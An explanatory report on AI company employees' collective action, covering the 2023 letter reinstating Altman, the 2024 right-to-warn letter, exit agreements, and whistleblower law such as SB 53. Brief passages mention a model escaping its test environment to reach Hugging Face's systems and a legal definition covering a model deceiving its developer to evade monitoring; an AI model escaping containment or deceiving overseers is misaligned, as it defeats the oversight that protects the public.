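Microsoft had given the signers somewhere to go. The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge* lists its report of the Microsoft announcement at 12:17 am Pacific time on Monday and its report of the staff letter at 6:49 am. In the announcement, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would lead a new research team and that Microsoft would quickly provide the resources they needed (Fortune, 2023). The signers went further, writing that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for all OpenAI employees. Microsoft had not commented on whether it would hire everyone when *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) covered the story that evening. But Salesforce, another software company, was publicly offering to match the pay of OpenAI researchers, including those on work visas.

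These offers made it less risky for staff to carry out the threat, and therefore to make it. In the threshold model, someone who would wait for 400 signatures if resigning meant unemployment might wait for only 100 if it meant a new job with the same colleagues. Lower thresholds can raise the final count by much more than the number of people whose minds the offers changed, as in the imaginary company of 1,000.

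The employees' shares had a similar effect. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading an offer to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December, and Shontell judged it "as good as dead" without Altman. The risk of losing shares by leaving early usually discourages employees from protesting. Here, Altman's dismissal threatened to make the shares worthless, so staff had a financial reason to oppose it and less to lose by resigning. Each departure would also have reduced the value of the remaining employees' shares, which made signing more attractive as the number of signatories rose.

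For most employees who held OpenAI shares, the best result was for the threat to bring Altman back without their having to leave. Moving to Microsoft was a poor substitute. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team* speculated that Microsoft would replace lost equity with its own shares, in packages worth more than $10 million for people who had been at OpenAI for several years, but employees had no such guarantee when they signed the letter.

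Senior managers also signed the letter, which removed another usual deterrent, the worry about what managers will think. They included Murati, who had been running the company until the day before. Sutskever's signature was more surprising, because he had voted to dismiss Altman and had told staff on Sunday night that Altman would not return. By Monday he was publicly apologising and calling for the board to resign, though he was still a member. Employees who had assumed that the directors knew something damaging could now see that one director had changed sides.

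### How the board gave way

The remaining three directors did not yield when they saw the signatures. The Irish Times reported on Tuesday that efforts by staff and investors had so far failed, and that the board was prepared to test whether employees would really quit. According to the letter, the directors had told executives that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. A board that sincerely believed this would have been extremely hard to pressure into conceding, since it might not have seen even the loss of the entire workforce as a defeat.

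To keep the company going without Altman, the directors had appointed Shear and discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was "not excited" by the idea, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned it down. Without a merger, the board risked governing a company with a new chief executive and hardly any staff.

Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced a deal to bring Altman back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, Courthouse News noted in its coverage of the 2026 trial. It also described texts between Nadella and Altman about possible new members. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman returned to the company but not to their board seats, and Altman accepted an internal investigation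 into his conduct. The staff had won the reinstatement they asked for, but not a completely new board.

Investors and Microsoft pushed for the same outcome. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, and South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that some investors were considering writing down the value of their stakes to zero. But they could not outvote the directors. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure was meant to "resist pressure from investors", according to the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra. Employees, unlike investors, could take away nearly everything the board controlled. Microsoft's offer strengthened that threat, and pressure from employees and investors together probably worked much better than either would have alone.

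It is hard to tell from this case how many signatures would make a board concede. The count had reached 747 by Monday night, and the board held out for about another day, so the last few signatures did not decide the outcome. A smaller number might have been enough, since losing the 505 people who had signed by Monday morning, including most of the leadership, would already have crippled the company. The case shows that a nearly unanimous staff with jobs waiting elsewhere can help reverse a board's decision within days, but not that 97% is necessary, or that 97% would have succeeded if the chief executive and the investors had opposed the staff.

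### What the signatures meant

The simplest explanation for the number of signatures is that staff meant what they signed. The board had removed a popular chief executive without giving employees a convincing reason, and had then named two replacements in a weekend. People who believed in OpenAI's work had reason to think the directors were wrecking it. Noam Brown, a research scientist, wrote that everyone was united and that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". Some people signed despite unusual personal risk. Boris Power, the head of applied research, wrote that he would lose his visa if he resigned, and dismissed this as a detail. Money was also a motive, but an employee who signed to protect their shares would still have wanted the letter to succeed.

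Yet it was also becoming awkward not to sign. The letter listed its signatories by name, and by Monday night only about 23 people were missing, so anyone with a staff directory could identify them. Those who refused to sign were now visibly dissenting, and they faced either Altman's return as their boss if the letter succeeded or the possibility that most of their colleagues would follow him to Microsoft if it failed. Toner said in May 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. McCauley testified that the board had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say that there had been "an evil coup". Her account of the calls is secondhand, and they would show that the two men campaigned for support, not that they threatened people who withheld it.

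Threshold models cannot distinguish between these explanations. One person may sign after seeing 500 names because the movement now looks likely to win, and another because they fear standing out, but both have a threshold of 500. Kuran's concept of preference falsification captures the difference, but measuring it would require something like a secret ballot, which OpenAI's staff did not hold.

The clearest evidence about motives concerns the leaders. Murati had helped document concerns about Altman before the dismissal, yet she signed the letter demanding his return. When a lawyer asked Sutskever in 2026 about changing sides, he testified, "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed." He did not say that he had been wrong about Altman's honesty. He had stayed off the internet that weekend and at first did not know about the staff revolt, but The Irish Times reported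 that employees pressed him to switch once it was under way. His stake in OpenAI, worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, gave him a reason to want the company to survive, though he did not give it as his motive.

The letter was not a reliable sign of confidence in Altman, because two of its most influential signers, and perhaps many others, lacked that confidence. The two may still have wanted what the letter demanded, since someone can distrust a chief executive and still prefer his return to the collapse of the company.

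Pressure probably affected the later signatures more than the early ones. Two-thirds of the staff had signed before most of them could have seen a nearly complete list, so fear of being among the last holdouts is unlikely to explain why most of them signed. It may explain a good part of the rise from 91% to 97%. However, managers' signatures and phone calls could have influenced people from the start, and the 2026 testimony came mainly from directors and executives, not from the engineers and researchers who made up most of the signatories.

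Some staff had doubts about the outcome. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. Only about two dozen of her colleagues had not signed the letter that helped to bring the new directors in, so if more than that number shared her worry, some of them had signed it. In March 2024 the investigation concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

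## June 2024: the right-to-warn letter and the protections that followed

In a letter made public on 4 June 2024, eleven people from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let current and former employees warn the public about the risks of advanced AI. Only five of the thirteen still worked at either company, and four of those five withheld their names. By comparison, nearly all of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter in November 2023 to bring back their chief executive. Lawmakers in California and Washington later wrote protections to address the problem the signers described, but these mainly cover employees who report a danger privately to the authorities and offer little to someone who signs an open letter.

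### OpenAI's exit agreements

In mid-May 2024 Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss Altman, and Jan Leike left OpenAI. They had led its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Leike at first said only "I resigned", and former colleagues were not talking either.

The company's exit paperwork explained the silence. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), published by Vox on 17 May, described an agreement that forbade departing employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even telling someone that the agreement existed would break it.

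A non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism of an employer, has little force without a penalty for refusing to sign it or breaking it. At OpenAI, the penalty was losing equity. People who leave a startup early normally forfeit only unvested equity, which they have not yet earned through years of service. OpenAI's documents also put vested equity, likely worth millions of dollars, at risk for people who refused to sign and for people who signed and later criticized the company. Confidentiality agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but Piper called this threat unusual.

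Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. He had quit because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as AI approached human-level ability. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), his refusal put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, and he said publicly that he had given up the money.

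OpenAI retreated within a week. After the story appeared, a spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources understood this as a change of policy. The next day Altman admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement, in which he wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". Piper then published documents with Altman's signature that gave the company broad power over employees' equity, which were hard to reconcile with his statement unless he had signed them without reading them closely.

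On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was also releasing most of them from their non-disparagement agreements. The exceptions were agreements that bound both sides.

OpenAI's defence that it had never taken back anyone's equity was weak, because a threat can keep people quiet without being carried out. But it helps to explain why the company gave in so quickly. OpenAI lost little by dropping a power it said it had never used, whereas keeping it would have given every new recruit a reason to doubt the value of their pay. One former employee's refusal, a leak to a journalist and complaints from staff who read her story were therefore enough to win the concession, without a petition or a walkout.

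### What the thirteen asked for

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argued that AI companies know things outsiders do not about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how likely various harms are. It said the companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments, none to share it with civil society, and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments could supervise the companies effectively, the letter argued, current and former employees would be among the few people able to hold them to account. Yet confidentiality agreements allowed those employees to raise concerns only with the company that might be causing the problem.

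Ordinary whistleblower law did not help much, because it focuses on illegal activity such as fraud. In 2024, a researcher who thought her company had tested a dangerous model for one week when it needed three months probably could not have named a law the company had broken. *The Future of AI Regulation*, Smulison's article for the National Whistleblower Center, contrasts AI staff with workers in nuclear energy and aviation, who have clearer statutory protection.

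The signers asked companies for four commitments. The first was to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to stop punishing such criticism by withholding vested benefits such as equity. OpenAI had conceded most of this to its former staff twelve days earlier, but the signers wanted it from every company building advanced AI. The request covered only "risk-related" criticism, so a company could still have forbidden a departing employee to complain about a manager's temper.

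The signatories also wanted an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They asked for the anonymity to be verifiable, presumably so that nobody would have to rely on the company's assurances. Finally, they asked companies to support a culture of open criticism, in which employees could raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.

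The most contentious request was that companies not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signers accepted that employees should not release such information unnecessarily, and that they should first try an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, the signers wanted employees to remain free to go public. A company that agreed to these terms could have reduced its risk of leaks by building a channel its staff trusted.

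### Who signed

The published list gives each signer's employer and whether they still worked there, even for those who withheld their names.

| Signer's position in June 2024 | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI employee | 0 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI employee | 5 | 2 |
| Current Google DeepMind employee | 1 | 0 |
| Former Google DeepMind employee | 1 | 0 |

None of the current OpenAI employees who signed gave their names, while five of the seven former employees did. Thirteen signatories are too few for statistics, but this is the pattern one would expect if signing by name was much riskier for people still employed at OpenAI. Former employees no longer had jobs there to lose, and OpenAI had just released most of them from their promises not to criticise it. The two former employees who stayed anonymous may have worried about how future employers would react, or about their chances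 of selling their shares, since OpenAI was private and controlled when its staff could sell.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. He wrote at the time that he supported the right to warn in principle but had nothing to warn about at Google DeepMind or at Anthropic, his previous employer. An employer can tolerate such a statement more easily than an accusation, so his signature is weak evidence that Google DeepMind was a safer place to dissent.

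OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and was growing, so the four current employees who signed were at most about 0.5% of staff, roughly a tenth of the share of Google's workforce that signed the Maven letter. This doesn't show how many colleagues agreed, because nobody outside the group knows how many people the organisers approached. The right-to-warn signers also lacked the managers' support and the job offers that had made the letter backing Altman safer to sign.

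The group's influence depended on whether journalists and lawmakers believed its members, so it could still have an effect without threatening to stop work. The exit agreements had just given the public a documented example of the problem. Three of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, also endorsed the letter, and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig represented the group without charge. TIME's *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers From the Public* (2024) quoted Lessig's argument that employees are "an important line of safety defense" that disappears if they cannot speak without retribution.

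The letter's own effect is harder to establish. OpenAI made its clearest concession before the letter came out, in response to the Vox stories. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cited AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements as a reason for Congress to act. The exit agreements may therefore have influenced lawmakers more than the letter's thirteen signatories did.

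### Replies and objections

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Google DeepMind did not comment publicly, according to TIME. Neither company committed to the four requests.

OpenAI also pointed out that it already had an anonymous hotline for staff concerns and a safety committee that included board members. These gave the signers only part of what they wanted. An employee who distrusts management has little reason to use a hotline that management set up, unless reports also reach someone outside the company. Without an outside recipient, the company also decides for itself whether it has dealt with the complaint.

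A more serious objection concerned confidentiality. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that disclosing confidential information from a leading AI company could itself be dangerous, however good the motive. A description of how a model evaded its safeguards might help others defeat them, and details of a training method might help a less careful rival. The signers had tried to limit this risk by asking employees to use internal and official channels first, but they did not specify who would decide whether a channel was adequate or had failed. If each employee decides, one person's mistake could release information that nobody can take back, but a company given that decision could remove the right to go public by declaring its own process adequate.

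Achiam also worried about trust between colleagues. Product teams might stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they expected the researchers to criticise a launch in public, and the researchers would then know less about the risks they were supposed to reduce. The same concern applies to whistleblowing in other industries, where legislators have usually decided that the public's interest in hearing about serious dangers outweighs this concern. They have also usually told whistleblowers to go to a regulator before going to a newspaper.

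### Company policies and the complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that anonymous whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the company's agreements had required employees to get its permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive any right to the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips. SEC rules forbid obstructing anyone who wants to report a possible violation of securities law. OpenAI answered that its policy protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork.

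The complaint was a way around the gap the signers had identified. No regulator was responsible for enforcing a right to warn about AI, but the SEC could act against an agreement that kept people from talking to it. It could do much less for an employee whose concern had nothing to do with investors.

Companies also made some changes voluntarily. In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on how employees can raise concerns. The same month Anthropic wrote into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models, that staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy. It also promised not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. This is close to what the letter's thirteen signatories had requested on criticism by former employees. But a company can rewrite its own policy, and employees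 may have no claim in court if the company ignores it.

### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a broader AI safety bill, SB 1047. The whistleblower sections have applied since 1 January 2026. According to FindLaw's text of the law, a company that trains frontier models may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for making certain reports, or use a contract to prevent the employee from making them. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate.

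An employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the state's new rules for frontier developers or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The second ground does not require a breach of any law, so on paper it addresses the signers' main complaint about whistleblower protection. But the threshold is high. Sayidali and colleagues summarise a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so a researcher who expects a model to harm ten people would have to rely on some other law.

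The definition of a covered employee excludes even more people, because it includes only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, these include death or injury caused by losing control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Someone on a safety team probably qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the training computers and notices that a colleague has switched off a safeguard may not.

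The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two tiers of protection. All employees are protected when they report violations of SB 53 itself, but only covered employees are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation. The institute considers it unclear who counts as covered. Lawmakers had earlier planned to include any employee or contractor, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces the narrower scope to late amendments. Employees cannot easily find out before reporting whether they are covered, so a cautious person whose status is unclear will probably assume they have no protection.

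SB 53 goes furthest on internal reporting. It requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to give covered employees an anonymous way to report. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must send monthly updates on its investigation to the person who made the report, and quarterly summaries of reports and responses to its officers and directors. Directors who receive these summaries cannot easily claim later that they were not told. The company still controls the channel, which does not include the independent expert organisation that the signers wanted.

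A covered employee who sues successfully under California's *SB 53* can recover attorney's fees. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law's remedies as incomplete. It also says the law protects employees who "warn the public", which is an overstatement because the law's list of protected recipients includes neither the public nor the press.

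New York relies on a more general statute. Sayidali and colleagues describe it as the exception among state laws, most of which protect only reports of legal violations. In September 2026 the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure website, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Staff can therefore report to a body outside their company, though not one that specialises in AI.

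### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the same proposal in the House. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors at AI companies, whether or not they work on safety, when they report a problem to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or a manager able to deal with it.

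The bill would cover violations of federal law involving AI, security lapses that could let someone steal the technology, and failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Federal employees have worked under a similar standard for decades, and courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe before reporting a danger.

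In a recent incident, an OpenAI model undergoing cybersecurity tests broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who had seen the danger beforehand and told a government body. They conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee at all. The employee would not need to identify a broken law or predict 50 casualties to be protected under the federal bill.

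Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete the requirement that the company failed to respond appropriately. Under that requirement, an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response.

They also identify people the bill leaves out. Outside evaluators often test a frontier model before its release under an agreement between their organisation and the developer. They may see the developer choose favourable results or ignore alarming ones, but it neither employs them nor contracts with them individually, so the bill would probably not cover them. It also would not protect someone who reports a breach of only state law, such as SB 53. Transparency International U.S. (2025) warned Congress in a letter that a federal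 whistleblower act would achieve little if Congress also stopped states from regulating AI, because whistleblowers would have fewer legal violations to report.

Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could win back their job and receive twice their lost pay with interest. For a senior researcher, this might be only a fraction of the loss, because the bill does not explicitly mention equity and courts have not settled how to treat unvested shares. The bill also does not bar an employer from using a foreign employee's immigration status against them. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to cover both, which would reduce two of the strongest pressures on AI staff to stay quiet.

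Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her concerns had nothing to do with it. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Under the bill, an employee would have to show only that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, not that it was the main reason. Gitau and colleagues would go further and have courts presume retaliation if a company acts against an employee within 90 days of a report, unless the company can show otherwise.

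By late 2026 Congress had not passed the bill on its own. In June Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democratic senator, had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the House and the Senate's armed services committee had each approved their own version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for the whistleblower bill in the same week. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that other groups were still trying to add unrelated measures to the defence bill on 2 November, so its contents were not yet final. Any bill that Congress has not passed by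 early January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced.

### Europe

European law comes closest to what the signers wanted on public warnings. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. People can report inside the company or to the authorities, including through an anonymous channel that the European Commission's AI Office opened in November 2025. The directive also protects people who go public after the authorities fail to act in time, or who reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger when they do so.

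The directive protects reports of breaches of EU law, so it may not cover reports of a danger that the AI Act does not address. It also does little for most frontier AI staff, who work in the United States. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, outside the EU, but British whistleblower law has long covered dangers to health and safety, even when the employer has broken no law. British law also protects disclosures to the press under strict conditions. A DeepMind employee in London may therefore have stronger legal protection than a colleague doing the same work in California.

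### Why open letters remain exposed

SB 53 and the federal bill would probably not have protected the right-to-warn letter even if both had applied in June 2024. The signers addressed AI companies and the public, not an attorney general or a member of Congress, and they described broad categories of risk, not a specific danger from a particular model. SB 53 protects employees, so it would also have excluded the eight signers who had already left. US law on concerted activity covers employees who act together over their working conditions. It might have helped the current employees with their demand about exit agreements, but it is less suited to a warning about human extinction.

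Official reports are also less useful to an organiser than a letter, because colleagues do not see them and they therefore cannot start a cascade. California exempts reports under SB 53 from its public-records law, so a hundred employees could each warn the attorney general about the same model without learning that anyone else had done so. One well-documented report can still start an investigation even if 99% of the staff disagree with it, so the signing share does not measure a whistleblower's influence.

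Gitau and colleagues propose that Congress protect people who go public when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when a danger is serious and imminent. This proposal is similar to the last of the four commitments the signers requested in 2024. Even with that amendment, the law would protect someone who reveals a specific danger, but probably not someone who signs a letter asking their employer to refuse a military contract or to develop AI more slowly.

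## 2024 and 2025: appeals to the governor, the courts and the attorneys general

Staff who cannot stop their employer themselves can appeal to someone with legal power over it. In September 2024 more than 100 current and former AI company employees asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign the AI safety bill SB 1047, but he vetoed it. In April 2025 a dozen former OpenAI employees told a court that the company should stay under its non-profit's control, and nine signed a letter asking two state attorneys general to intervene. OpenAI kept the non-profit in control, mainly because the attorneys general could have gone to court to stop the company from ending that control.

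### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train, as well as costly modifications of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write and publish a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year from 2026. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could have sued for damages and for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of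 the computing power used in training, rising to 30% for later violations. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk's company xAI supported it, according to *SB 1047 our side of the story* on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

AI company staff had already influenced the bill before they campaigned for it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, opens with three paragraphs from the right-to-warn letter, which was then two weeks old. The committee recommended stronger whistleblower protections, and its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said she had helped to add them because industry insiders reported feeling muzzled by non-disclosure agreements. The final bill protected any employee who told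 the attorney general or the labour commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer had broken no law. (SB 53, the later law, gives this protection only to certain safety staff.)

These protections met little resistance. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about the protections in long letters to lawmakers. The companies objected to mandatory testing and legal liability, which would have cost them far more.

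### Two former employees answer OpenAI

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024 from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security and states lack the expertise to manage them. Kwon also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

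William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had signed the right-to-warn letter, replied the next day. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), addressed to Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature, they wrote that they had left because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI safely, honestly and responsibly. They were "disappointed but not surprised" that it was lobbying against the bill.

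They supported this with examples from inside the company. They wrote that OpenAI had claimed to have strict security controls despite a major breach, and had dismissed a colleague partly for raising security concerns. They also said it had allowed GPT-4's release in India in violation of its own safety procedures. Kokotajlo told The Markup that this was an early deployment by Microsoft to a few thousand users in 2022 without the required approval. He thought SB 1047 would either have prevented it or led an employee to report it promptly.

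The two also disputed OpenAI's arguments. They said that the federal proposals it preferred would not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe, and that leaders in Congress had said they were unwilling to pass meaningful AI regulation. Companies would gain nothing by leaving California, they argued, because the bill applied to anyone doing business there. They added that OpenAI had already promised to meet most of the bill's requirements voluntarily, to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul, and that the main difference was that it would have to show the public it was keeping those promises.

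The letter contained little new information. Saunders and Kokotajlo linked nearly every incident to an existing news report or public statement, though several of those had originally come from former employees. They added their own word that the reports were true and that the problems were serious enough to make them quit. As former researchers at OpenAI, they could speak credibly about whether the company followed its own procedures, but they knew no more than other informed observers about whether Congress would act or engineers would leave the state.

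They also wanted the public to read the letter, and shared it with Politico first, according to Business Insider. The Assembly passed the bill six days later by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the amended version the day after. The Senate had already passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 in May, so the letter probably changed few votes.

### The September statement

On 9 September, with the bill on Newsom's desk, a larger group of employees made a shorter and milder appeal. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported around 120 signers. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as easier access to biological weapons, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for them. The statement did not accuse any company of wrongdoing.

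The best breakdown of the signatories comes from the San Francisco Standard, quoted in Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*. It covers the 113 people who had signed when the statement came out.

| Signers | Number | Employer's position on the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Current staff of Google DeepMind | 19 | Opposed |
| Current staff of OpenAI | 15 | Opposed |
| Current staff of Meta | 3 | Opposed |
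| All others | 76 | Varied |

A third of the signers, 37 people, were therefore contradicting their current employer. The other 76 were former staff, current staff of Anthropic and xAI, and people who withheld their names, but there is no reliable count of each group. Some of the anonymous signers may also have worked at companies that opposed the bill, which would make 37 an underestimate.

The best-known signers risked much less. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google, and Jan Leike had left OpenAI. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal, worked for companies that thought the bill worth passing.

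OpenAI's 15 signers were at most 2% of its staff, but only four current employees had signed the right-to-warn letter in June, all anonymously. The 15 appear to have given their names, since Tech.co mentions anonymous signers separately. Signing may have been easier this time because employees could endorse a bill without saying anything about what happened inside the company.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to a threshold based on a model's cost and size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

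Wiener replied that Newsom was criticising the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office could have raised these points while there was still time to amend it. Wiener's statement appears in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a press release from the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

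The veto is the clearest evidence against the idea that a small number of insiders can sway a powerful official. Newsom's message did not mention the employees or the whistleblower protections, but he agreed with much of what they had told him. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that companies must adopt safety protocols. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, saying that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. The employees had given expert testimony that the risks were real and that testing was feasible, but Newsom's stated objection was to how the bill decided which models to regulate, a question on which they had no special authority.

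Newsom may have had reasons beyond those he stated. Google had told lawmakers that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, and more than 130 startup founders had signed a letter against it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and the mayor of San Francisco also opposed it. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly that "substantial problems" remained after the August amendments. Newsom had warned in May that California could put itself in a "perilous position" by regulating too much.

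Labour unions, Hollywood actors and more than 4,000 people who called the governor's office in September also supported the bill. Its sponsors cited a poll in which 77% of California voters were in favour, although the Center for AI Safety, whose campaigning arm co-sponsored the bill, had commissioned the poll. None of this persuaded Newsom, so another hundred signatures from AI staff probably would not have persuaded him either.

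The campaign was not a complete failure. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier AI, and their June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as narrower than its predecessor, relying on transparency instead of prescribing safety standards.

### OpenAI's plan to end non-profit control

Former staff had more leverage in their next dispute, which was over OpenAI's corporate structure. Since 2019 OpenAI's non-profit had run the business through a for-profit subsidiary. Investors' returns were capped, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. In December 2024 the company said it wanted to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The non-profit would receive shares but give up control. OpenAI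 said it needed a more conventional structure to raise enough money for advanced AI. Part of a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of 2025.

Musk, who now ran a competitor, was already suing to stop it. In April 2025 twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, Saunders and Rosie Campbell, asked the court to consider an amicus brief, which lets people who are not parties to a case offer information or arguments. Their lawyer was Lawrence Lessig, who had represented the right-to-warn signers.

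The twelve had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, so they could describe what its leaders had told staff. According to the brief, executives had called non-profit control essential to the mission and had used it to recruit people who might otherwise have worked elsewhere. The twelve argued that giving it up would therefore break a promise to employees and donors. OpenAI's charter also committed it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that came close to building human-level AI first. The twelve warned that a company answerable to shareholders would have little reason to honour that commitment.

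This evidence mattered because the legal dispute was partly about what OpenAI had promised and to whom. People who attended a charity's staff meetings can say how its leaders explained the purpose that its founding documents state in general terms. OpenAI answered that the non-profit was not going away and that its mission would stay the same. It also pointed out that some of the twelve now worked at Anthropic, which was itself a public benefit corporation. That was a fair reason to check their account for bias, but it did not show that they had misremembered what executives told them.

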